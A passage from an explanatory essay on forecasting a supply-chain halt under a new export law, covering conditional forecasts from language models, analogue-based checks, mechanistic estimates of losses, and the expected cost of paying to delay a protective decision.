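To estimate p_new, the company could look at a different reference class, such as countries that already had the power to block exports, and count how often they used it. It could also ask a language model for two forecasts, one assuming the government will use the law and one assuming it will not. Firms including FutureSearch already sell conditional forecasts like these. They are cheap enough to run for dozens of scenarios, whereas a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

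Conditional forecasts are less proven than ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year ago and found them significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in November thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. A model answering a conditional question can also mistake correlation for cause. Companies with a second supplier may have suffered more halts than others because companies that expected trouble were more likely to look for one. A model asked what happens to such companies could wrongly conclude that a second supplier makes halts more likely. The institute is testing whether AI systems can tell cause from correlation in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows.

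The company also has to check whether the original forecast already accounts for the new law. A base rate counted from past deliveries doesn't, but the forecast of an agent that has read the news might, and mixing in p_new would then count the same risk twice. The simplest remedy is to ask the agent for p_old, p_new and q separately and combine them by hand.

### Checks before relying on a forecast

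Asking to see the analogues has the best direct evidence. Experiments by Green and Armstrong and by Nikolopoulos and colleagues found small to moderate gains. It works well with methods that store their cases. A language model can also list analogues, but they may not be the cases that produced its probability, so the user should use them as material for Neustadt and May's table, not as an explanation of the forecast.

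Another check is to report how far the current situation is from its nearest past analogue. War forecasting offers some evidence for this, since switching from ShapeFinder to ViEWS when good matches were scarce did better than using either system alone. But a small distance can mislead when the mechanism has changed. In January 2020, a small distance between the new coronavirus and SARS would only have made analysts who compared the two more confident.

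When the mechanism behind a pattern may have changed, the natural check is to name in advance what would end the pattern. Liptay and colleagues' better forecaster considered far more often than the ordinary agent how its forecast could go wrong, but the two systems also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation. Instructions about how to reason can also backfire, as the prompt to use Bayesian reasoning did. The check is most useful when the company chooses a fact that it can observe. If the manufacturer writes down today that a single refused export licence would halve its value of q, it will find it harder to explain the refusal away later.

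A mechanistic model is the strongest check where a good one exists, as with the physics models for record-breaking weather. The manufacturer has no such model of a foreign government's decisions, but it can calculate the consequences of a halt without any past cases. If it holds eight weeks of stock and a new supplier would need 30 weeks to start deliveries, a halt would stop production for 22 weeks, which gives a figure for L.

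The company may also be able to pay to delay the decision. Suppose it can reserve capacity at a second supplier for three months for $2 million, and that by then it will be clear whether the government means to use the law. There is a 20% chance that it does, in which case the company then pays the full $10 million for protection. Otherwise, the company accepts the old 5% risk of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $5 million. The expected total is 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = $8 million, compared with $10 million for protecting itself now and $14 million for doing nothing.

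That advantage depends on no halt occurring during the wait. If the 50% risk under the new law is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a halt in the first three months is 12.5%, and the expected total rises to about $10.3 million. Protecting immediately is then slightly cheaper.

A small step also has to be reversible. The officials who followed the Korean example escalated gradually in Vietnam, and each increase in troops made it harder to withdraw.
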